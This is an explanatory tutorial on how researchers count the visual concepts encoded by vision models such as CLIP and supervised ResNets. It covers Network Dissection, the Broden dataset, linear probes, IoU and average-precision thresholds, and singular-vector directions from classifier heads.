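# Measuring shared concepts across vision models trained with different supervision

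## What it means for a vision model to encode a concept

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and computes an output from it, most often a guess at what the image shows. Some vision models learn from photographs that people have sorted into classes, and others learn from photographs paired with text from the web. Two models with different training can classify about equally well, and their accuracy doesn't show which visual properties each one represents, such as stripes, wheels, streets or the colour pink. To find out, a researcher can collect images that people have labelled for such properties, test which properties show up in each model's internal numbers, and compare the resulting lists. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) worked out the basic method in *Network Dissection*. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) adapted it in *Interpreting CLIP* to compare models trained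 on captions with models trained on class labels.

### From image to class scores

Most of a vision model is its image encoder. The encoder passes an image's pixels through many layers and outputs a fixed-length list of numbers called the image's representation. The encoder's architecture is called its backbone. For example, ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, while ViT-B/16 is a transformer that treats the image as a grid of small patches. Every layer produces its own representation, but Crabbé and colleagues study the last one because the classifier works directly on it and the models they compare differ most consistently there.

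The classifier is a linear head, a matrix W with one row per class. To score class k, the head multiplies each number in the representation h by the matching number in row k and adds up the products, which gives score(k) = W(k) · h. The model's answer is the class with the highest score. ImageNet, the standard labelled dataset for this work, has 1,000 classes, so an ImageNet head has 1,000 rows. Because the head can only take weighted sums, it can tell lions from tigers only if the encoder has already represented them in a way that a weighted sum can separate.

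### Three ways to train the model

The encoder and head of a supervised model start from random weights and learn together from ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. Crabbé and colleagues trained their own supervised ResNets for 90 passes through the data because they knew of no public supervised version with the same small modifications as the ResNets they wanted to compare them with.

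A zero-shot model learns from captions. The best-known family is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map their inputs to the same vector space. In each batch of N pairs, the encoders learn to match captions to images. The contrastive loss falls as the cosine similarity between the vectors rises for the N true pairs and falls for the N² − N false pairs. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, and training used no list of classes.

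Captions contain information that a list of object names leaves out, which is the main reason to expect a caption-trained model to encode different concepts. Radford and colleagues found tentative evidence of this on Kinetics700, a set of human action videos, where CLIP without further training beat a classifier fitted to the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 by 14.5 percentage points. They speculate that text gives wider supervision for concepts involving verbs than ImageNet's noun labels do.

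A finetuned model is a zero-shot model trained further on ImageNet labels. Crabbé and colleagues finetuned for ten epochs, at a learning rate about thirty times smaller than the initial rate for their supervised ResNets. Because the finetuned model starts from the zero-shot model's weights, some agreement between the two is expected. Agreement between a zero-shot model and a supervised model with the same backbone is more informative, because neither started from the other's weights.

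The table gives their accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP models. The second figure in each cell is the average over five test sets with altered or unusual images, such as sketches.

| Model | Encoder learns from | Linear head | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | image-text pairs | built from class names | 60% / 44% | 68% / 60% |
| Finetuned | image-text pairs, then ImageNet labels | starts from the zero-shot head | 76% / 43% | 81% / 55% |
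| Supervised | ImageNet labels | learned with the encoder | 70% / 30% | 80% / 41% |

The finetuned and supervised ViT-B/16 models differ by one point on ImageNet and by fourteen on the unusual images, so they have learned different things. But zero-shot and supervised models differ in their data as well as their supervision, and either could cause a difference in concepts.

### A classifier written in words

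For a model with no training on classes, the text encoder supplies the head. To make the row of W for the class "lion", one runs a phrase such as "an image of a lion" through the text encoder and scales the resulting vector to length one. The other classes' rows are made the same way. The score for "lion" is then the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the phrase's vector, multiplied by the temperature, a constant from training that doesn't change any ranking.

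The wording of the text matters somewhat. A bare class name can be ambiguous, as with "crane", which names both a machine and a bird in ImageNet. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over bare names, and that averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

The finished head has the same shape as a supervised one, so a researcher can apply the same analysis to all three kinds of model. Each row also works as a test for one named thing, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) treats text prompts as linear probes for this reason. A researcher could create a row for "striped" in the same way. But this doesn't help compare CLIP with a supervised model, which has no text encoder to produce the row, so a fair comparison has to define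 "striped" with pictures.

### Concepts, directions and probes

In this literature, a concept is a visual property with a human name for which labelled images exist. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines a concept by a set of example images, in some experiments only 30 from a search engine. The concept need not be one of the classes the model learned. Tests of this kind will not detect a property that nobody has named or labelled, even if a model responds to it consistently.

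A direction is a vector of length one in the representation space. Projecting an image's representation onto the direction means multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products, which gives one score per image. Suppose representations had two numbers instead of hundreds, and take the direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Image | Representation | Score along v |
|---|---|---|
| zebra | (2, 3) | 3.6 |
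| striped shirt | (4, 1) | 3.2 |
| red ball | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| plain wall | (3, −2) | 0.2 |

Both striped images score higher than both plain ones, so v separates striped images from plain ones. Neither of the two numbers does this alone, because the first is higher for the wall than for the zebra, and the second is higher for the ball than for the shirt.

A probe is any simple test of this sort, whether a single direction or a trained classifier. To find a direction for "striped", Kim and colleagues ran striped photographs and random photographs through the network, trained a linear classifier to separate them, and took the vector perpendicular to its boundary. The direction depends on the examples. When they fitted a direction to pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because executives often wear suits. A random set of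 images also produces a direction, so they repeated the fit, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts whose results were consistent.

The other approach is to fix the directions before looking at any concept labels. Bau and colleagues tested the network's individual units, which are the axes of the space. Crabbé and colleagues used the singular vectors of the linear head. A concept such as "striped" then counts as encoded only if it lines up with one of these directions.

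### Readable, carried by one direction, used

"The model encodes stripes" can mean that a probe can read the concept from the representation, that a single direction in the representation corresponds to the concept, or that the model uses the concept to classify images. Papers often treat these claims as the same, though each needs its own evidence.

In the weakest sense, a model encodes a concept if the concept can be read from its activations. *FastCAV* (2025), a paper on computing concept directions quickly, uses this as its working definition and says that a model has learned a concept at some layer if the concept's images are separable there from random ones. "Learned" may be too strong, because some concepts are readable before any training. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen probed untrained networks with random weights and could read colour perfectly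 from the upper layers of a ResNet-50. In pictures of large letters made up of small letters, a probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified both the large and the small letter with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. Training on one property made the others harder to read but left them above chance. So a readable concept may owe little to training, and a trained model can keep information that its task doesn't need.

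A failed probe does not prove that a model lacks a concept, because the concept may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, lists concluding "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the improper uses of probing. So when probes find a concept in one model but not in another, the second model may still encode it.

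A linear probe is itself a direction, so any concept it can read has some direction carrying it, found by searching the whole space with the labels in hand. The stronger claim is that one direction from a list fixed in advance, such as the individual units, is enough. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts that matched single units in a 256-unit layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, then rotated the space at random and counted again. The count fell by 80%, even though the rotation destroyed no information, since the rest of the network could undo it and classify exactly as before. In the invented example above, rotating the axes until one lay along v would likewise give "striped" its own unit without making it any more readable.

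Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, reached a similar conclusion without rotating anything. Using Broden, Bau and colleagues' set of labelled images, they compared the best single filter (a convolutional unit) for each concept with a learned combination of filters. The combinations did better on average, and up to four times better for some colours. For most kinds of concept, accuracy at detecting whether an image contained the concept kept improving until around 50 filters were combined. A count based on single units will therefore miss many concepts that a linear probe would find.

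A direction that tracks a concept in one kind of image may not track it in another. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reports this "fragmented linearity" after testing 46 vision encoders on concepts such as number, age and object identity, each across several very different kinds of image. More modern encoders came closer to having one direction that tracks a concept across all of them. Whether a direction passes a study's test can therefore depend on which images the study includes.

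To show that a model uses a concept, one has to test how changing the model's representation affects its output. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe is trained after the fact and plays no part in the model's own computation, so its success establishes only a correlation between representation and property. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same objection from philosophy, noting that probing relies on what information is present, while the question is often whether the model uses it. Kim and colleagues therefore also compute whether a small push of the representation along the "striped" direction would raise the score for "zebra", and report the fraction of zebra images for which it would. More drastic tests delete the component of the representation that lies along the direction or, as in *Signals Are Present, Predictions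 Fail* (2026), a study of how models read diagrams, replace the informative internal states with an average over the dataset and measure the effect on the answers. A drop in performance is evidence of use, but Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged result is only weak evidence that the model does not use the concept, because it may hold the same information elsewhere.

How well a probe can read a concept from a model's representation does not always match how much that part of the representation affects the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the parts of the representation belonging to the objects between images changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those parts, but swapping them no longer affected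 the prediction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) separates the direction used to read out a concept from the direction that shows how the prediction responds when the amount of the concept varies, since the two can differ.

Concept counts and overlaps are evidence only for the first two claims, that a concept is readable and that a single direction carries it. They do not show that the model uses the concept, because they involve no intervention on the model. Crabbé and colleagues take their directions from the linear head, which responds to them by construction, but they found that they could remove the least important 80% of these directions without a substantial loss of accuracy. Their concept count covers all the directions, so a concept can enter the count through a direction that the classifier hardly needs.

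### The measurement in outline

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose images with labels for many concepts. For each concept, set aside images that contain it and an equal number that do not.
2. Run the images through the encoder and project each representation onto every direction on a fixed list.
3. For each concept and direction, measure how well the scores rank images with the concept above images without it, and apply a threshold. Crabbé and colleagues require an average precision, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, of at least 0.9.
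4. Count the concepts for which at least one direction passes. A concept that passes along ten directions still counts once.
5. Repeat for each model and intersect the sets.

A model's concept set is C = {c : AP(c, v) ≥ 0.9 for at least one tested direction v}, where AP(c, v) is the average precision of direction v for concept c. The concept count is the size of C. The overlap of the three kinds of model is C(zero-shot) ∩ C(finetuned) ∩ C(supervised). This overlap depends only on concept names. For example, "striped" is shared by the zero-shot and supervised models if it meets the threshold in both, even if the two directions are unrelated or also respond to other things.

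## Choosing the labelled images

Few image collections have labels for hundreds of different visual properties, so most concept counts rely on the same one, Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset). Bau and colleagues assembled it for *Network Dissection*, and Crabbé and colleagues reused it. Its contents determine which concepts can be counted in a model, and how easily.

### What Broden contains

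Bau and colleagues built the Broden dataset from five older datasets. ADE supplied scenes, objects and their parts, and Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part supplied more objects and parts. OpenSurfaces supplied materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplied textures. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. Crabbé and colleagues report that Broden contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts.

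| Category | Example | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | street | 468 | 38 |
| Object | flower | 584 | 491 |
| Part | headboard | 234 | 854 |
| Material | metal | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | swirly | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | pink | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to 1,376 concepts, 179 more than the stated total of 1,197. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, gives the same figures without explaining the difference. Some words probably belong to two categories but count only once in the total. For example, a door can be an object in one photograph and part of a car in another.

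To combine the datasets into Broden, Bau and colleagues merged synonyms so that each concept corresponds to an English word. They ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and they rejected 29 synonyms as too general, such as "machine" for "car". They kept only concepts with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" counts as cat, leg and black.

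The labels mark the exact pixels for objects, parts, materials and colours, but apply to the whole image for scenes and textures. Bau and colleagues needed the pixel labels because they compared the region where a unit responds with the region that a concept occupies. Crabbé and colleagues have one vector per image, so they only need to know whether the image contains the concept. A photograph with a dog in one corner therefore gets the same dog label as a portrait of a dog.

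This simplification matters most for colours. The average colour appears in 94% of Broden's images, presumably because a few pixels are enough to earn the label, and only about 4,000 images lack it. A probe for "black" therefore has to pick out the unusual images with no black in them. A model could fail that test and still distinguish a black cat from a white one.

### Building the positive and negative sets

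Each concept has a positive set of images that contain it and a negative set of equally many images that don't. An average texture would have 140 images in each set.

Using equal numbers of images with and without each concept makes scores for rare and common concepts comparable, because average precision depends on the share of positives. A random ranking scores about 0.5 when half the images are positive and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is. A balanced set also makes a probe look better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a probe flags 90% of the images that contain a concept and 5% of those that don't. About 95% of the flagged images contain the concept in a balanced set, but fewer than 5% do if the concept appears in only one image in 365.

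Choosing the negatives is harder. Crabbé and colleagues describe theirs only as images that do not contain the concept, but in Broden a missing label can mean that nobody checked. OpenSurfaces labels materials but not objects, so one of its photographs can show a chair and still end up among the negatives for "chair". Mistakes like this lower the score of a good probe.

A probe can also pass without detecting its concept. All the "striped" positives come from the textures dataset, whose images mostly show a single surface filling the frame. That dataset supplies at most about 6,600 images (47 textures times 140), a tenth of Broden, so if the negatives are a random sample, nine in ten will be other kinds of photographs, such as rooms and streets. A direction that only separates close-ups of surfaces from ordinary photographs would then pass for "striped", "dotted" and "meshed", even though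 it doesn't distinguish between them.

In both of the OpenAI zero-shot ViT models that Crabbé and colleagues examined, the top three concepts for the direction that matters most to the classifier were meshed, flecked and perforated. They concluded that such directions respond to regular alternating patterns. But the top three for a ViT-B/16 trained on another dataset, LAION-2B, were stained, scaly and cracked, and stains and cracks are usually irregular. All six words are texture labels, so these directions may partly respond to the kind of photograph the textures dataset contains.

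Bau and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring each concept only on images with at least one label from the same category. A unit for "striped" then has to distinguish stripes from other textures. The restriction doesn't help when a concept usually appears against the same background within its own source, as boats do against water.

### Gaps and repeats in the vocabulary

Bau and colleagues' check with human raters gives some idea of how much a count misses because Broden lacks a suitable label. They took units whose descriptions people had already agreed on, from an AlexNet trained on places, and asked raters whether Broden's label also fitted the images that activated each unit most. Raters accepted 71% of Broden's labels and 91% of the human descriptions in the last convolutional layer, compared with 37% and 82% in the first. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% to Broden's colours and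 textures, which matched only a minority of the first-layer units well. A unit can also receive the wrong label. Zhou and colleagues show one that people described as a window detector but their method labelled "chequered".

Concepts missing from the labelled images distort a comparison between models mainly when they affect some models more than others. Broden may have this problem, because it has no category for actions, written words or artistic styles, which captions mention and ImageNet's class names mostly don't. If caption training teaches a model such concepts, a Broden count will understate the effect of that training.

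Scenes and objects make up about three quarters of the entries in Broden's table, while textures, materials and colours make up under 7%. Suppose one model passes on all 90 textures, materials and colours and on 300 scenes and objects, while another passes on 400 scenes and objects but none of the 90. The second model scores higher, 400 to 390, despite missing three whole categories. Scenes also have the smallest image sets, which makes them the easiest concepts to pass by luck.

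Some concepts appear twice under different names. Crabbé and colleagues list the top three concepts along each model's most important direction, and several of the lists contain near-synonyms:

| Model | Concepts | AP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, OpenAI, zero-shot | moon bounce; inflatable bounce game | 0.99; 0.99 |
| ResNet-101, YFCC-15M, zero-shot | temple; temple east asia | 0.98; 0.95 |
| ResNet-101, YFCC-15M, finetuned | pantry (as a scene); pantry | 0.97; 0.97 |
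| ResNet-50, YFCC-15M, zero-shot | polka dotted; dotted | 0.98; 0.97 |

Some of these pairs probably share photographs, since a "moon bounce" scene is a picture of an inflatable bounce game. Each pair adds two to the concept count, and two to the overlap if both models pass. Crabbé and colleagues found that an average direction in a zero-shot model passes the test for between 3 and 16 concepts, depending on the model. They assumed that Broden has no duplicates and concluded that these directions mix many concepts, but some of that mixing may be one concept with two names. Duplicates raise the counts of all the models, so a large difference between two models would probably remain without them, but a difference of a few concepts might not.

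### The same model with different photographs

The choice of photographs can change the result even when the model and the method stay the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues analysed a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, once with 19,733 photographs from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both sets belong to Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

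One study used Network Dissection to label a model's units with two sets of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 units that received a label from both sets, 60 received very different labels according to the paper's main text, and 69 according to its appendix. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Units that respond to two things explain little of the disagreement, because only 7 of the 69 units passed the threshold for both of their labels.

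They then used each set to fit a direction for each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both. The directions worked well on photographs from their own set, where a random positive scored higher than a random negative 92% of the time on average in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. Yet the cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept averaged only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. So these concepts could be read using either set, but the fitted direction depended on the photographs. The low similarity doesn't prove that the two directions behave differently, because the numbers in a representation are often correlated, so different weightings can rank images in much the same way. Trying each direction on the other set's photographs would be a better test.

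Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the two sets of photographs are too different. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Balanced sets would remove that difference in frequency, but they would not change what surrounds the concept. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A probe for "bed" trained on Pascal could therefore rely partly on the person or animal.

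Some concepts are also much harder than others to detect from a model's representations. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the representations of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. They calculated average precision as if one image in 365 contained the concept, to match the 365 place classes. The median was 7.6% for the concepts, compared with 37.5% for the place classes in the model trained on those classes. These scores can't be compared with Crabbé and colleagues' threshold of 0.9, which applies to balanced sets, but they vary widely among concepts. "Tennis court" scored 74%, "bathtub" 11%, "cup" 1.3% and "sculpture" 0.7%. The same model will therefore get a higher concept count on a dataset of mostly easy concepts, such as tennis courts, than on one of mostly hard concepts, such as cups.

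Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a model's decisions using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain. This advice doesn't suit comparisons between models, because a concept that every model scores well on reveals no difference between them. They also recommend using photographs that resemble the model's training data. A comparison between CLIP and a supervised model can't fully follow this advice, because CLIP learned from web images and the supervised model from ImageNet, and photographs similar to ImageNet's might favour the supervised model. Their evidence on the choice of photographs comes from a single place-recognition model, so the size of the effect in CLIP is unknown.

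### Birds, everyday objects and edited photographs

Other labelled collections avoid some of Broden's problems, usually by covering less. CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of birds with labels for 312 attributes, such as leg colour or belly pattern. COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used both in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched the labels to the units of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a few active units out of many.

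Every CUB image shows a bird, so a probe can't score well by distinguishing close-ups of surfaces from streets. But CUB can't be used to test whether a model encodes streets or wheels, and its attributes overlap, as "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" do. COCO's object names are more distinct, but it has no labels for attributes such as "striped". Klotz and colleagues got notably higher matching scores on COCO than on CUB, which they attribute to COCO's smaller and more distinct set of concepts. Scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. THINGS, which sorts photographs under 1,854 object names, covers far more objects than COCO, but object names alone aren't enough to test for "striped" or "pink" either.

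Klotz and colleagues also tested whether a unit that matches a label responds to the concept itself or to something that often accompanies it. They used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect. In the bird pairs, one attribute changes, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. In the COCO pairs, one kind of object disappears. Adding spots should activate a unit that represents "spotted breast" but not one that only tracks the background usually seen with spotted birds.

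Larger TopK autoencoders, a common design, matched the labels better when trained on CLIP's representations of CUB, up to 2,048 units, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Across all the autoencoders, those that matched the labels better also tended to respond better to edits on the bird images. On COCO this relationship disappeared, and it became negative when each label was matched to a single unit. So agreement with labels on ordinary photographs can overstate how well a unit represents a concept, and the same could happen with directions taken from a linear head.

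Edited photographs also need checking. People rejected 36% of the 2,504 COCO pairs that passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. Klotz and colleagues estimate that there are errors in up to about 10% of the bird pairs that nobody inspected individually.

Measures that need no labels cannot yet replace labelled images. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several such measures that researchers use to judge vision autoencoders, including sparsity and the similarity of the images that activate a unit. The measures did not correlate with one another or with a score for how well a language model could predict a unit's activity from a verbal description of the unit.

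### Checks before using a dataset

1. Count the concepts in each category and the positive images for each concept. Set a minimum number of images before running any model, and report results by category as well as in total.
2. Compare the positive sets of every pair of concepts. If two sets consist mostly of the same photographs, count the pair as one concept. Synonyms with separate photographs need a search by name.
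3. Draw negatives from the same source as the positives, and only from images that annotators labelled for the same category. Then repeat the test with negatives from the whole dataset. If a concept passes only in the second test, the direction may be detecting the source.
4. Look through some of the negatives for unlabelled examples of the concept, starting with concepts on which the models disagree.
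5. Check how well the photographs suit each model. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this by retraining only the last layer of their place-recognition model to reproduce the model's own answers on the new photographs. It reproduced 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, while a bird classifier reached 89.3% on CUB's test images. If one of the models in a comparison scores much lower than the others, the dataset may put it at a disadvantage.
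6. Repeat the count with a second dataset. The totals will differ, but if one model encodes more concepts than another, it should usually still do so for the categories that the two datasets share.

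## Deciding when a concept counts as encoded

Once the images are labelled, a researcher must decide which directions to test and how well a direction must perform for a concept to count as encoded. Bau and colleagues tested single convolutional units and compared regions within images, while Crabbé and colleagues tested directions taken from the classifier and compared rankings of whole images. The concept counts from these two procedures can't be compared, and both procedures depend on choices that could favour one model over another.

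### Network Dissection: comparing regions

A convolutional unit computes a small grid of activations for each image, showing where the unit responds. Network Dissection treats this grid as a rough outline of a concept and compares it with the concept's labeled outline.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the activations of unit k at every location.
2. Find the level T that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, over all locations in all images.
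3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labelled image and mark every pixel where the activation reaches T. These pixels form the unit's mask, M.
4. For each concept c, compare the mask with the labelled region L by their intersection over union: IoU(k, c) = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. The sums run over all images that have a label from the concept's category.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04. Otherwise the unit gets no label.
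6. Count the distinct concepts among the labels. Bau and colleagues call this the number of unique detectors.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the labels for "wheel" cover 3,000, and 300 pixels belong to both. The union is 3,700 pixels and the IoU is 300/3,700, or 0.08, so the unit passes. The IoU uses pixel totals from all the images, so a unit can miss the concept in many images and still pass. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single filter for "dog" had no overlap with the dog in many images, often because no activation in those images was high enough to enter the mask.

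Step 5 also limits the count by allowing each unit to contribute only one concept. Fong and Vedaldi show a filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, that seems to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Network Dissection would label it with whichever animal had the highest IoU, and the other two would be counted only if each was the best label for some other unit. The rule also usefully prevents a unit from adding both "dotted" and "polka dotted".

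The 0.5% in step 2 limits the IoU of common concepts. A mask that covers 0.5% of all pixels can't overlap much with a concept that covers a large share of them, even if every marked pixel is correct. For a colour, which can appear in any image, the maximum IoU is roughly 0.005 divided by the colour's share of all pixels, so a colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can't reach 0.04. Each pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels and has a maximum IoU of about 0.055.

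### Is an IoU of 0.04 too low?

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) is a philosophical review of the evidence that networks store concepts in single units. Freiesleben calls the 0.04 IoU threshold surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. The best units they show reach an IoU of only about 0.30. In ResNet, the architecture with the most detectors, a small fraction of units pass the threshold, and these match only about a quarter of Broden's concepts. Up to 37 units match the single concept "airplane".

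The threshold is lenient. If a mask and a labelled region are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means that they share about 8% of their area, and 0.30 means that they share 46%. But a mask can have a low IoU either because it lies mostly outside the concept or because it lies entirely inside and covers only a small part. A unit that responds only to dogs, and marks a twentieth of their area, has an IoU of 0.05. It detects dogs precisely but outlines them poorly, and the 0.5% rule makes such cases likely for large objects.

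Bau and colleagues' best defense of their labels is a test with human raters, who judged 71% of the labels at conv5 to be good descriptions. Each rater saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted and answered whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered the 194 of the layer's 256 units that had an agreed human description. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by kind of concept, raters accepted 86% of the scene labels and 75% of the object labels, but only 39% of the texture labels. They accepted 96% of people's own descriptions of the texture units, so the texture labels deserve less trust than the overall figure suggests.

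This test shows that most labels fit the images that activate a unit most strongly, which would be unlikely if an IoU above 0.04 were just noise. It doesn't show that 0.04 is the right threshold, because the ratings aren't separated by IoU and the labels just above the threshold could be much worse than average. It also can't detect labels that are too broad. If a unit responds only to dogs but is labeled "animal", raters who see fifteen images of dogs will agree that the label fits.

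Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) confirmed this weakness in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. For each label that fitted a unit, they added the label to random other images until twice as many images had it, then checked whether the unit's score fell. A score based only on the most activating images never fell. IoU fell for 99.8% of units, and for 94% when they deleted half of the correct labels at random. IoU is therefore a sensible measure of fit, even if 0.04 is a low threshold.

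Freiesleben's remaining objection is that a matching region doesn't show what the unit does for the network. He cites later experiments in which removing single units lowered accuracy on the affected classes by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. This is an argument against saying that a unit represents a concept in the full sense, but counting detectors doesn't require that claim.

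### Singular vectors: taking directions from the classifier

Crabbé and colleagues work with the encoder's final vector, which has no grid of locations, so they can't compare regions. They take their directions from the linear head W. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each right singular vector vᵢ is a direction in the representation space, and each left singular vector uᵢ is a pattern of class scores. The head in effect projects the representation onto each vᵢ, multiplies the result by the singular value σᵢ, and adds that much of uᵢ to the class scores. The vectors vᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to each other.

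Suppose a classification head has two classes, with the row (3, 1) for "lion" and (1, 3) for "tiger". The first singular vector is (0.71, 0.71), with a singular value of 4, and it raises both scores equally. The second is (0.71, −0.71), with a singular value of 2, and it raises "lion" and lowers "tiger". An image with the representation (2, 1) gets 6 points for each class from the first direction. The second adds 1 to "lion" and subtracts 1 from "tiger", so the final scores are 7 and 5. The first direction captures what the two classes have in common, and the second captures what separates them. Because singular vectors combine evidence about many classes, it makes sense to look along them for properties such as "striped" or "meshed".

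Crabbé and colleagues test every right singular vector with a nonzero singular value, and count a concept as encoded if its average precision (AP) reaches 0.9 along at least one of them. Unlike Network Dissection, this procedure does not limit each direction to its best label. The filter for animal torsos would add "sheep", "horse" and "cow" if all three passed, so the count can exceed the number of directions.

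### Average precision by hand

AP is the average of the precision values at the images that contain the concept. The precision at an image is the share of images that contain the concept, counting from the top of the ranking down to and including that image. The table shows four rankings of four positive images (P) and four negative ones (N), with the highest score on the left.

| Ranking | Precision at each P | AP | Passes at 0.9? |
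|---|---|---|---|
| PPPNPNNN | 1, 1, 1, 4/5 | 0.95 | yes |
| PPPNNPNN | 1, 1, 1, 4/6 | 0.92 | yes |
| PPNPPNNN | 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.89 | no |
| NPPPPNNN | 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.68 | no |

The second and third rankings each have exactly two positive–negative pairs in the wrong order, but only the second ranking passes. AP penalises mistakes near the top more heavily because a negative image there lowers the precision at every positive image below it.

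A single mislabelled image lowers the AP more when a concept has fewer positive images, and it can exclude a rare concept altogether. Suppose a direction ranks every image correctly except for one negative in first place. With 10 positive images, the minimum in Broden, the AP is 0.80 and the concept does not count as encoded. The AP rises to 0.91 with 38 positive images, the average for a scene, and to 0.97 with 140, the average for a texture.

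For large sets, an AP of 0.9 is demanding but well short of perfect. A direction that puts 70% of the positive images at the top and ranks everything else at random scores about 0.90, while one that puts only half of them at the top scores about 0.82. So "wheel" could pass with a direction that detects car wheels but not bicycle wheels, if most of the wheels in the photographs belong to cars.

Crabbé and colleagues took the idea of scoring directions by AP from *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021), which used it to find units in the language model GPT-2 that respond to a concept such as "bird". Suau and colleagues treated each unit's output as a prediction of whether a sentence contained the concept and ranked the units by AP. They needed no threshold because they only wanted the best units for each concept. They also tested the top units by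 fixing the outputs of a few dozen of them at their usual level for "bird", and the model began to write about birds. Crabbé and colleagues adopted only the scoring and added the cut-off of 0.9.

### Labels that are too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested AP in the form that Crabbé and colleagues use, with the labels as the truth and the direction's scores as the prediction. With real units, AP fell as it should, for 99% of units after they deleted half the labels and for 96% after they doubled them. In simulations, it fell in only 89.5% of cases after doubling, just below their pass mark of 90%, so they call the measure borderline. The failures occurred only where exactly half of the images had the label. Doubling the labels then gives every image the label, so AP is 1 however the images are ranked. This wouldn't happen in Crabbé and colleagues' procedure, which always includes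 images without the concept.

Their balanced sets create a different problem, because a direction can score well for a concept it doesn't distinguish from similar ones. Suppose dogs appear in 1% of a dataset's images and other animals in another 1%, and a direction responds equally to all animals. Over the whole dataset, half of the top-ranked images show dogs, so the AP for "dog" is about 0.5. In a balanced set, only about one negative in a hundred shows another animal, so the AP is about 0.99. The direction passes the test for "dog", and by the same reasoning for "cat", "horse" and every other animal in the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues' good result for deleted labels doesn't cover this case, because they scored units on datasets that kept the images with deleted labels among the negatives.

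IoU was also better than this form of AP at picking the right concept. Oikarinen and colleagues scored units with known meanings, such as a classifier's class outputs, against the correct concept and many wrong ones. On a scale where 1 means every correct pair outscored every wrong pair, whole-image IoU averaged 0.81, this form of AP averaged 0.69, and ordinary correlation between activations and labels did best at 0.88. Researchers who want to know both whether some direction separates the images and which concept a direction encodes could report correlation over the full dataset alongside AP.

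### Moving the thresholds

Both groups say their thresholds don't affect their conclusions. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable. This finding applies only to the IoU cut-off of 0.04, not to the 0.5% activation level, which limits how high colours and other large concepts can score. Crabbé and colleagues state in a footnote that all their conclusions about concepts hold at thresholds of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95.

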